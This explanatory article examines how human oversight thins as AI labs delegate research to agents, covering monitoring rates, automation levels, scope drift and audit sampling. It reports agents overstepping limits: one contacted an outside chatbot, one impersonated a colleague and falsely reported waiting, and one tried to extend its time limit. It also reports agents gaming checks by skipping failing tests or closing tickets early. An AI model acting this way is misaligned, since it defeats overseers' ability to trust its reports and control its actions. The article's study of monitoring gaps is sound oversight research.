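# Loss of human oversight in long-running delegated AI research

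## Delegated AI research and the review that remains

Delegated AI research is research or engineering on AI systems that an AI agent carries out over hours to weeks from a high-level request. The agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the output and chooses its next step, until it reports the task finished or a person stops it. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, now hand much of their own development work to such agents. Their staff set the goal and limits of a task, read a small part of what the agents did, and accept the rest without reading it. Critics and the companies themselves fear that this could lead to a loss of oversight, in which people can no longer tell in time whether the work meets their intentions. Loss of control goes further, because people can no longer correct the work. Oversight can be lost through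 deception by an agent or through ordinary mistakes that nobody catches, and these call for different remedies.

A project from April 2026, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes, gives an idea of what such a task looks like from request to result. Agents built on Anthropic's model Claude received an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The rubric had a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. A method scored by the share of the gap it closed:

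(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

From there the agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. They closed 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who had worked for about a week. The agents' work took 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing.

People examined this project closely at the start, when they set the question and the rubric, and again at the end, when they read the score and tried the method elsewhere. In between, the agents designed every experiment, over the equivalent of a hundred eight-hour working days. The score was good evidence that the agents had met the rubric but weaker evidence that they had found something useful, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale.

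Other tasks are easier to check by their results. In a second case from Anthropic, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer pointed Claude at the live incident with some text and access to the cluster. Claude tried one environment setting after another, isolated the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two to three days. An engineer can see whether the jobs run without reading any of that work, but this doesn't show whether the fix has damaged anything else.

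### Four activities that pass for oversight

"Oversight" covers at least four activities, and a company can do a great deal of one while doing almost none of another.

In automated monitoring, a separate AI system reads transcripts (the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, actions and results in one run) and flags the suspicious ones. Anthropic has two layers of monitoring, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and an offline monitor reviews the record afterwards. Raj's *AI is now building AI* cites Anthropic's figure that the online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, which works out at about 21,000 blocked actions. As of June 2026, OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic after the event, with a delay of around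 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which reports on an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. An offline warning may arrive after someone has already merged the code.

Reviewing a result means examining the finished product, such as a code change, a table of measurements or a written conclusion, and judging whether it is good enough to use. The researcher who requested the work usually does this, and at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Reviewers don't have to read the transcript, and sometimes they barely look at the product. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person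 four years. Checking that the error rate fell is much easier than reading 800 fixes in unfamiliar code.

Auditors examine a sample of the work closely to draw conclusions about the rest, which nobody has read. Those conclusions are sound only if the auditors chose the sample at random or know how their selection was skewed. Transcripts that people read because a monitor flagged them don't meet this condition. They were selected because they looked suspicious, so the share of faults among them is not an estimate of the share in all the work. Examining a chosen part of the work and accepting the rest unread can still be called selective audit, as long as nobody mistakes the chosen part for a random sample.

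The last form of review is approving or rejecting a step that is expensive or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or relaxing the monitoring of agents. An approver can decide without reading a transcript, and often has only a summary and a recommendation. The signature establishes who is responsible, but not that the signer found anything out independently.

These activities can also happen at different times. In September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot, which it was not supposed to do. According to the timeline that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) takes from OpenAI's own disclosure, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run did not end for another two and a half hours.

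### How much of the work agents lead

Denain, Kwon and Ho, of the research institute Epoch AI, published a scale in 2026 for how much of a research task AI performs. It has six automation levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. According to Mint, an AL5 system would identify a problem, determine what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, with no person involved.

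Most current work falls at two lower levels. At AL3, "AI collaborates", Pistillo and colleagues write that agents "do large chunks under close human direction", while people "still make calls and stitch things together". At AL4, "AI leads", agents "complete most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", and people "supervise, course-correct, and approve outputs".

The step from AL3 to AL4 changes how a person oversees the work as well as how much of it they do. At AL3, people have to combine the pieces themselves, so they must look at them and tend to notice when two do not fit. Nobody planned this oversight, and no company counts it. At AL4 it largely disappears, and deliberate supervision has to replace it. A task gets the same AL4 rating whether the person supervises it very well or barely at all.

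Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, applies Epoch's scale to the company's own operations. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. AL3 alone must therefore account for over 64%. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

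The 26% figure comes from an index that Anthropic derived from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic cautions that standard methods are lacking and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. The figure is also an average, and Pistillo and colleagues observe that people may keep a marginal role in most tasks while agents already lead every task in a particular line of research. Outside checks have so far been partial. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot retrace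 how METR reached its conclusions.

Unlike Anthropic, which measures leadership, OpenAI measures effort. In November 2026 it reported that its research organisation was using 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, defines an agent workday as eight hours of continuous work by an AI agent and gives the earlier level as 0.5. Pistillo and colleagues also give 5.7 per workday of human labour, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, which would come to about eight per day worked for someone with a five-day week. Agent effort has risen on either reading, since as recently as June it was still below total human labour at OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's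 *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Even on the lower reading, each researcher's agents do about 46 hours of work per eight-hour day. A researcher who spent the whole day watching them in real time could follow less than a fifth of it. By mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen.

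This matters more because the agents are unreliable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts their success rate without human help at 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Part of that rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. It is 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Agents working alone therefore fail at more than half of the shorter tasks, and somebody has to notice which ones. That can be hard because, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports, assignments that look complete may contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

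### How much of it people read

Anthropic's offline monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Further automated review thins these out, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. People therefore read one flagged transcript in 2,000. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it does give the rate at which the monitor flags them, one to two per thousand, and Pistillo and colleagues use that rate to recover the total:

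- at two flags per thousand, 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week, of which 50 is 0.0001%;
- at one flag per thousand, 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week, of which 50 is 0.00005%.

Reviewers read one transcript for every one to two million that the agents produce, and they read it after automated filtering and an AI-written summary.

OpenAI's public figures are older. *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* (Williams et al., March 2026) reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of transcripts over five months. If "tens of millions" means 10 to 100 million, the number of alerts is between 0.001% and 0.01% of the number of transcripts, the range that Pistillo and colleagues use.

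| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | one week, reported September 2026 | five months, reported March 2026 |
| Transcripts | 50 to 100 million (derived) | tens of millions |
| Reaching human review | about 50 | about 1,000, if people read every moderate alert |
| Share of all transcripts | 0.00005 to 0.0001% | 0.001 to 0.01% |
| Cases for people per week | about 50 | about 46 |

The last row suggests that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic read similar amounts, about fifty cases a week at each company, although OpenAI's share is at least ten times Anthropic's. Almost the whole difference in the shares comes from the number of transcripts, which was far larger in Anthropic's later count. OpenAI's count predates the elevenfold growth in its agents' working time, so its present share may well be lower. The share can fall steeply even when reviewers do as much work as before. According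 to an earlier account of Anthropic's monitoring, in Help Net Security's June article, people read about thirty summaries a week. If that figure measures the same thing as the later fifty, human reading rose by two thirds.

Taken alone, one in a million is less alarming than it sounds. The figures come from the companies themselves, and nobody outside has published a check of them. They also cover only some platforms. Anthropic's describe its most-used internal one, and OpenAI says it monitors most of its deployment settings. More important, the figures count only reading prompted by a monitor's alarm. They leave out the reading researchers do when they inspect an agent's code, question a strange plot or rerun an experiment. This ordinary reading probably far exceeds the fifty cases a week.

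Evidence on whether people still review delegated work is limited and mixed. Anthropic has said that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idly waiting for human input, which would be odd if people had stopped checking the work. But it also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, which could mean that Claude has improved, that staff are paying less attention, or both. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's account, but counting transcripts would not reveal this kind of confusion.

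Reading everything is not a sensible standard either. For its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. They generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Nobody needs to read them all if the result is a proof that a computer can verify step by step. Most AI research doesn't produce anything so conclusive. The weak-supervision project ended in a score on a rubric, which doesn't show how the agents reached it or whether it will hold elsewhere.

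The monitoring figures do support the narrower conclusion that human safety reviewers at these companies see, through this route, only what an automated monitor has already flagged. Monitors sometimes miss things, and when they do, the reviewers have no reason to look, so the researcher who delegated the task is the only person left who is likely to notice. These monitors also check mainly for misbehaviour. An agent that splits its data wrongly by honest mistake has done nothing suspicious, so catching the error depends on someone reading the work in the ordinary way, which is the kind of review the companies publish least about.

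### Execution, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this whole shift "Handoff" and divide it into work execution, review and decision-making. Execution means doing the research, including writing code, generating and filtering training data, and supplying the signal that rewards a model during training. Review means monitoring agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results, and they note that public data exist mainly for monitoring. Decision-making consists of direction-setting, which means choosing questions and experiments, and authorization, which means approving consequential steps.

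The companies have delegated execution the most. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 and more than 90% by November, and Pistillo and colleagues judge that the companies are close to delegating execution completely. The companies are quickly delegating review too, judging by the fifty cases a week. They have delegated decision-making the least. People still set the higher-level directions at both companies, and senior staff and safety committees make the go/no-go decisions.

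The Apollo report's summary goes further than its evidence on this last point. It treats the rise from under 1% to 26% as evidence that agents increasingly take over high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment. But under the definition of AL4 quoted in the report, people approve the outputs. The growing share of AL4 work shows that agents make more of the small choices within a task, not that they decide what to release. According to the body of the report, such decisions remain under human control.

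The evidence of change in direction-setting is stronger, though still modest. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour that sent a session off course, and showed various models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better next step. The company's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments where the person had chosen badly, the comparisons can show that models are improving but not that they choose better than people in general. At OpenAI, pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the model of September 2026. For its successor in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex,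 the company's coding agent, according to Infobae. Their colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all of the ideas they named for both models.

Authorization has moved least, and it is also the part on which the companies have publicly committed to the least. Anthropic is considering whether to require human review and approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but it has not yet said which decisions.

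## What a scope leaves open and how work drifts inside it

Until a company settles which decisions need human approval, an agent's main limit is the scope of its task, meaning the goal, methods, resources, permissions and stopping point that a person sets. Suppose a company tests each new model with an evaluation suite, a large set of questions that produces a score for each of several categories. The suite has become expensive to run, so a researcher asks an agent to make it cheaper without changing what it measures. The agent may edit the questions and the scoring code, has a fixed computing budget and three weeks, and should stop when no worthwhile savings remain. This brief is more specific than many people would write, but it still leaves most of the decisions to the agent.

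### What each part of a scope leaves to the agent

The goal has at least three readings, because "what it measures" could refer to the scores, the ranking of models or the skills that the questions require. An agent that replaced every hard question with a slightly easier one might raise all the scores without changing the ranking. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh call the difference between what a person asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They distinguish delegating action (having someone else carry out a task) from delegating discretion (letting them judge how to do it). A person who sets only a goal delegates both action and discretion.

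Limits on method close less of this gap than they seem to. Passi and Singh point out that the phrase "removed outliers" in a scientific paper can hide judgements about which measurements counted as errors and how much variation the result could tolerate. A researcher who tells an agent to clean the data before analysing it leaves the same judgements to the agent, usually without listing them.

A budget caps an agent's spending but doesn't settle what the money should go on, so an agent can stay within its budget and still spend badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when tabular data have shifted away from what a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling models and further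 credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, a design that Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and the experimenters had encouraged them to use it. When the team repeated the tabular project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused.

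Permissions are harder to write down, because software usually lets an agent do far more than its task calls for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The chat software allowed the renaming even though it was outside the task, and few people would think to forbid it in advance.

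Deciding when to stop requires a judgement about quality, which agents often get wrong. One of the Claude agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. Users complain more often about agents that run too long. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) extracted 6,623 reported failures from 4,367 Reddit posts about delegated tasks. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress, while agents that stopped too early accounted for 4.5% of the reports.

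### Outside the scope, or wrong inside it

An agent acts outside its scope when it breaks a limit the person stated or plainly implied. Passi and Singh recount an example from tests that the company Sakana AI ran on a system for automating research. When the system's experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An agent does the wrong thing inside its scope when it respects every limit but produces work the person would reject, as the agents with unspent budgets did.

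Breaches and bad work within the limits call for different checks. A reviewer or a program can find a breach by comparing the agent's actions with the written limits. To find bad work within the limits, a reviewer has to know what the person who delegated it wanted and understand the work well enough to see that it falls short. A good result doesn't excuse a breach. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which users often felt regret when an agent had overstepped its authority, even though they rated its output a success.

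Some ordinary research decisions are hard to judge. Suppose the agent runs the old evaluation suite and its cheaper version ten times each to check that they agree, and one run of the cheaper version gives a very low score. The agent drops that run as an outlier, and nobody had told it not to. If it dropped the run because a server failed, and would have dropped a run of the old suite for the same reason, most researchers would approve. If it dropped the run because the score looked wrong, it has made the two versions seem more alike than they are. The log could contain the same line of code in either case.

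Changing a metric looks like a clearer breach, since the researcher asked for the measurement to stay the same, but it can still be hard to recognize as one. Suppose the suite uses an expensive model to grade long answers, and a cheaper grader gives the same mark on 99 answers in 100. Switching graders seems to be the kind of saving the researcher had in mind, but it isn't harmless if the disagreements cluster. If they all fall in one category that makes up 5% of the answers, the graders disagree on a fifth of that category.

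When an agent has to reduce costs, replacing a costly dataset is almost by definition part of its task. The replacement is also faithful to the request if the new questions are as hard as the old ones and test the same skill. The agent has at least processed both sets, but the researcher probably hasn't looked at either recently and can't judge whether they are equivalent from a note saying that the agent substituted an equivalent set.

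The researcher could settle some of these cases in advance with a stricter scope, for example by forbidding any change of metric or requiring approval for every excluded run. But a ban would rule out good shortcuts along with bad ones, and requiring approval only helps if the approver knows enough to tell when to refuse.

### Formal and real authority

In all of these cases the researcher has the right to decide and the agent has the facts. Economists have long studied this situation among people. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they modelled how one person can have the first while another has the second.

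In their model a principal, such as a manager, and a subordinate have to pick one of several projects. Neither knows at first which projects are good, and some are so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite. With probability α this is as good for her as her own choice would have been, and otherwise it is worth nothing to her. She accepts it because she has nothing better to go on. Before the cost of finding out, her expected benefit is

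E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

She keeps formal authority because she can always refuse. But the subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e.

OpenAI's figures imply that a researcher who did nothing but watch could follow about 17% of her agents' work. If we take that as a rough, generous estimate of E and assume that the agent always knows what it needs to (e = 1), the agent has real authority over about 83% of decisions. The researcher's loss depends on α. If α is 0.9, she still gets about 92% of what she would get by deciding everything herself with full information. If α is 0.5, she gets about 59%.

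Accepting work unread is therefore sensible whenever α is high and reading takes a long time, so a researcher who does it isn't necessarily careless. Aghion and Tirole gave managers another reason to hold back: subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when they expect to be overruled. This probably doesn't apply to AI agents, which have no obvious reason to try less hard because somebody checks the result. A more troubling difference is that the principal in the model knows α. A researcher who delegates for three weeks has to estimate it from the little she reads, and it can fall during that time.

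### Drift compared with other errors

Drift is one way α can fall. The work moves further and further from a fixed reference, such as the original request, through steps that each look acceptable. Other failures in long tasks have a more definite starting point, as the evaluation suite can illustrate.

| Pattern | What happens | In the evaluation suite |
|---|---|---|
| Single error | One step is wrong and later work does not depend on it | The agent mislabels one question |
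| Retained error | The agent keeps a wrong belief and reuses it | The agent misreads which category costs most and plans around that |
| Cascade | One error influences several later events | A faulty scoring function distorts five categories |
| Drift | Acceptable steps lead further and further from the reference | The questions get slightly easier with each round of savings |

Wang and colleagues looked for such patterns in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. They recorded contamination, their term for a retained error, in 74 runs, drift in 36 and a cascade in 23, with some runs showing more than one. They count any divergence from an explicit reference as drift, so some of the 36 may have involved steps that any reader would have rejected. They used a language model as the annotator and report no comparison with human annotators on the same records. Most of the runs were short attempts to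 answer a question, lasting tens of steps. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how common drift is in work that lasts for weeks, but they do suggest that errors tend to persist once introduced.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence that contradicted the error before the final failure. In 60 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input and either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the error. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

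A simple model, also from Wang and colleagues, shows why recovery matters. If a task has N steps and each is independently right with probability p, the chance that all of them are right is p^N. At p = 0.99, this falls below one half at 69 steps. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so the model adds a state in which the work is contaminated but not yet lost. Suppose, for illustration, that at each step clean work has a 0.03 chance of becoming contaminated and contaminated work has a 0.05 chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated work also has a 0.25 chance of recovering at each step, about six tenths survive, with the error rate unchanged.

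Recovery usually begins when somebody notices a wrong step. Work that has drifted may contain no wrong step, and then the drift is visible only when somebody compares the work with the original request.

### How acceptable steps add up

An agent can drift from its scope when it loses track of its instructions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a task lasting days produces far more. When the window fills, the software around the model typically replaces older parts of the record with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary can easily omit an instruction that hasn't mattered for thousands of steps. The agent can then violate that instruction without disobeying any text it can see. Because each new summary builds on the last, the instruction stays lost unless the agent rereads the original request. Compaction can also remove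 qualifications, and Wang and colleagues warn of summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified".

The agents in the shadow evaluations largely fit this account. They acknowledged explicit rules early on and ignored them later. The experimenters had told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a separate AI agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and the conference would have rejected them for this without review. Each agent also had credit for one paid review from the best reviewing tool available, but only one used it.

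Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to compaction, but their evidence does not isolate the cause. A software bug forced the experimenters to restart the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost accumulated context each time. They argue that the restarts mattered little, because the two runs failed in similar ways. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that forgetting does not explain all of the failures. That agent received its instructions again at every turn, but it still ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and handed in a draft with misformatted figures.

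Two projects are a small sample, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that the study's leaders are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could have influenced their work. This might have affected their judgement of an agent's creativity, but it could hardly have affected a page count.

Agents also drift when they pursue something they can measure instead of what the person wanted. In the evaluation suite, the agent can measure the cost after every change, but it can't directly measure whether the suite still tests the same thing. It therefore needs a stand-in, such as agreement with the previous version's scores to within a tenth of a point, and treats every change that passes as harmless. Some users in the Reddit study describe cruder cases. An agent judged on how quickly it resolved customer support tickets began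 marking them as resolved before customers had confirmed the fix. Another, asked to make failing tests pass, marked the tests to be skipped. Mittal and colleagues call this "deceptive optimization", and it accounts for 1.9% of the reports.

The same tendency appeared in the shadow evaluations. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. When the reviews were negative, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but left the weak experiments largely unchanged. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more persuasive.

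Analysis choices accumulate too. Ten yes-or-no choices, such as which runs to exclude and how to group the data, allow 2^10 = 1,024 versions of an analysis, and the reader normally sees one. Each choice also narrows the next. The agents in the shadow evaluations began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the result was weak, and moved on to something more modest. The tests were too weak to justify rejecting anything, but each decision looked reasonable because the idea had just failed a test, and both projects ended up with their least interesting option. In the tabular project, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no solution of this kind existed. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called that inference "a huge leap".

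Over months, the standard for judging agents' work can itself shift. According to Help Net Security, the Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe agent-written code, tests and documentation building up in a company's codebase, which agents consult when they start their next task and reviewers use to judge what looks normal. If the agents share a blind spot, their tests will miss the same problems. The rules around the agents can also loosen as staff grant one more exception to a permission or trim a monitoring rule that never caught anything real. The researchers worked from public descriptions of how the companies operate, so they could identify this drift as plausible but could not measure how far it has gone at any company.

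### Experiments on goal drift

Experiments with simpler tasks support the idea that agents take their standard from the work already in front of them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In some runs the agent's goal was to maximise profit, and in others to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured the opposite goal, though none directly told them to change course. The drift score was the share of the available money that an agent invested in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. An agent that invested 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2.

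When the instructions just stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift fell substantially in every model when the instructions also said that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

In a harder version, which resembled a research project with an intermediate stage, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, never made a misaligned investment choice in 240 such runs, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after an intermediate stage of only 16 steps. Across the models, agents drifted more by failing to sell the old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. This kind of lapse is hard to catch with a monitor that checks an agent's actions, because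 the agent's mistake is a failure to act.

Arike and colleagues then investigated why the agents drifted. When they replaced the intermediate stage with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not enough to explain it. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be continuing a pattern of behaviour. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and the team calls the evidence suggestive.

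Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored the state of the fund at each step:

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) ÷ total money

A fund with 75% of its money in the right shares and 25% in the wrong ones has a drift score of 0.25, and an agent can bring the score back to zero by correcting its holdings. Under the original pressures, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. On this evidence, the problem the earlier study found was largely solved.

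Drift returned when the newer models inherited another model's work. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and then had another model take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure before, generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test with an intermediate stage, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. When the experimenters changed the goal after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued to pursue the old one.

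Part of this may be a problem with the scope more than with the agent. GPT-5-mini struggled when the instructions did not specify that the budget included shares already held, and it followed the goal consistently once they did. The trading task is also artificial, with two opposed goals and a stream of messages designed to mislead. The effect of inherited work varied a good deal when Menon and colleagues moved to a simulated emergency room, and the models are older than those AI companies now use for research. Even so, agents in those companies constantly take over code, notes and half-finished experiments from other agents, so the inheritance result is the most relevant to them.

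### Why gradual change is hard to notice

Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate short scenarios covering 23 types of failure. Users tended to think the more serious types were harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability. These ratings are impressions of scenarios, and the study did not test whether users could detect the failures.

Ignored instructions make up 13.0% of the Reddit reports, departures from the expected course of work 11.5%, and unauthorised expansion of the task 7.5%. People only report failures they have noticed, so these figures can't show how many go unnoticed. The reports are also a poor guide to what users experience, because the ranking of failure types on Reddit was unrelated to how many of the 73 users had experienced each one.

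An older study of people checking other people's estimates gives more direct evidence that gradual change escapes notice. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman had laboratory participants check others' estimates of how much money was in a jar of coins. The estimates rose gradually over many rounds for some participants and jumped abruptly for others. Participants accepted overstated estimates more readily when the overstatement had grown gradually, and Gino and Bazerman concluded that this was partly because participants failed to notice it. Checking coin estimates differs greatly from reviewing research code, so the study supports the direction of the effect more than its size. The study also calls for some caution because Harvard University later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies.

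The evaluation suite shows how far small steps can go. In the invented example, the agent makes 4,000 changes in three weeks, and 3,600 of them are harmless. The other 400 each raise the score in the same category by 0.05 points. This could happen quite innocently if that category tests the reading of long documents. Long questions are expensive and also hard, so an agent looking for savings keeps replacing them with shorter and easier ones. A reviewer who compared the scores before and after a change would notice a shift of 1 point, which is twenty times the effect of any one of these changes. Together they add up to

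400 × 0.05 = 20 points

A model that would have scored 60 in this category now scores 80, and the company may believe it has built a much better model. A competent reviewer with full information would reject all 400 changes, so they count as faults, and the fault rate is 10%. An agent that wanted to inflate the score could have made the same changes, so a reader couldn't tell from the list of changes alone whether the agent meant to inflate it.

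The shift is this large only because the search for savings leads all the changes to move the score in the same direction. If each change had been equally likely to raise or lower the score, the net shift would typically have been about 0.05 × √400 = 1 point.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. Spread evenly over 21 days, the 400 changes raise the score by about 0.95 points a day, which is just too small a shift to notice. A reviewer who compared each day's suite with the previous day's would therefore miss the change for all three weeks, while one who compared it with the original suite would see a shift of 1.9 points by the end of the second day.

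## How the share of work to audit is calculated

Comparing the evaluation suite with its original version exposes drift, but it can easily miss a single bad change whose effect disappears in the total, such as a question paired with the wrong answer. Somebody has to read the change to find that fault. Suppose 40 of the agent's 4,000 changes are individually faulty in this way, a fault rate p of 1%, and the researcher has time to read 80 changes. Whether 80 is enough depends on why she is reading them. She may want to find out whether there are any faults, show that there can't be many, balance the effort of reviewing against the harm from missed faults, or discourage people and agents from cutting corners. These purposes lead to different formulas, so an audit that is large enough for one purpose can be almost useless for another.

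### Finding at least one fault

A change that the researcher picks at random contains a fault with probability p, and she notices the fault with probability s, the reviewer sensitivity. One audit therefore turns up a fault with probability ps, and n audits all turn up nothing with probability (1 − ps)^n. If she wants a probability c of catching at least one fault, she has to solve 1 − (1 − ps)^n = c, which gives

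n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − ps)

rounded up to a whole number. With 80 audits, a perfect reviewer (s = 1) has a 55% chance of catching something. A reviewer who notices half of the faults in front of her has a 33% chance. To reach 95%, the first needs 299 audits and the second needs 598. Real reviewers do miss faults, so the perfect reviewer is only a best case.

The formula assumes that the same change can be drawn more than once. The researcher wouldn't audit a change twice, so the exact number of audits a perfect reviewer needs is slightly lower, at 288. The correction is small because the sample is small compared with the pool of 4,000, and it shrinks towards zero as the pool grows.

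The chance of catching a fault depends on how many units people read and hardly at all on how many they leave unread. The 299 audits are 7.5% of 4,000 changes, but they would work just as well on 4 million changes, where they would be 0.0075%. A tiny audit rate therefore doesn't prove that an audit is too small. The number of units read is a better guide to what the audit could detect. At Anthropic, people read about 50 transcripts a week. These aren't a random sample, but if they were, they would give a 95% chance of catching a fault only if reviewers could find it in about 6% or more of all transcripts.

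Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use the same calculation to set a budget. In their proposal, independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research to find out whether they understand it. The unit is a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe, and a failure means that nobody responsible could explain some important part of it. They give the number of audits needed to find at least one failure:

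| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
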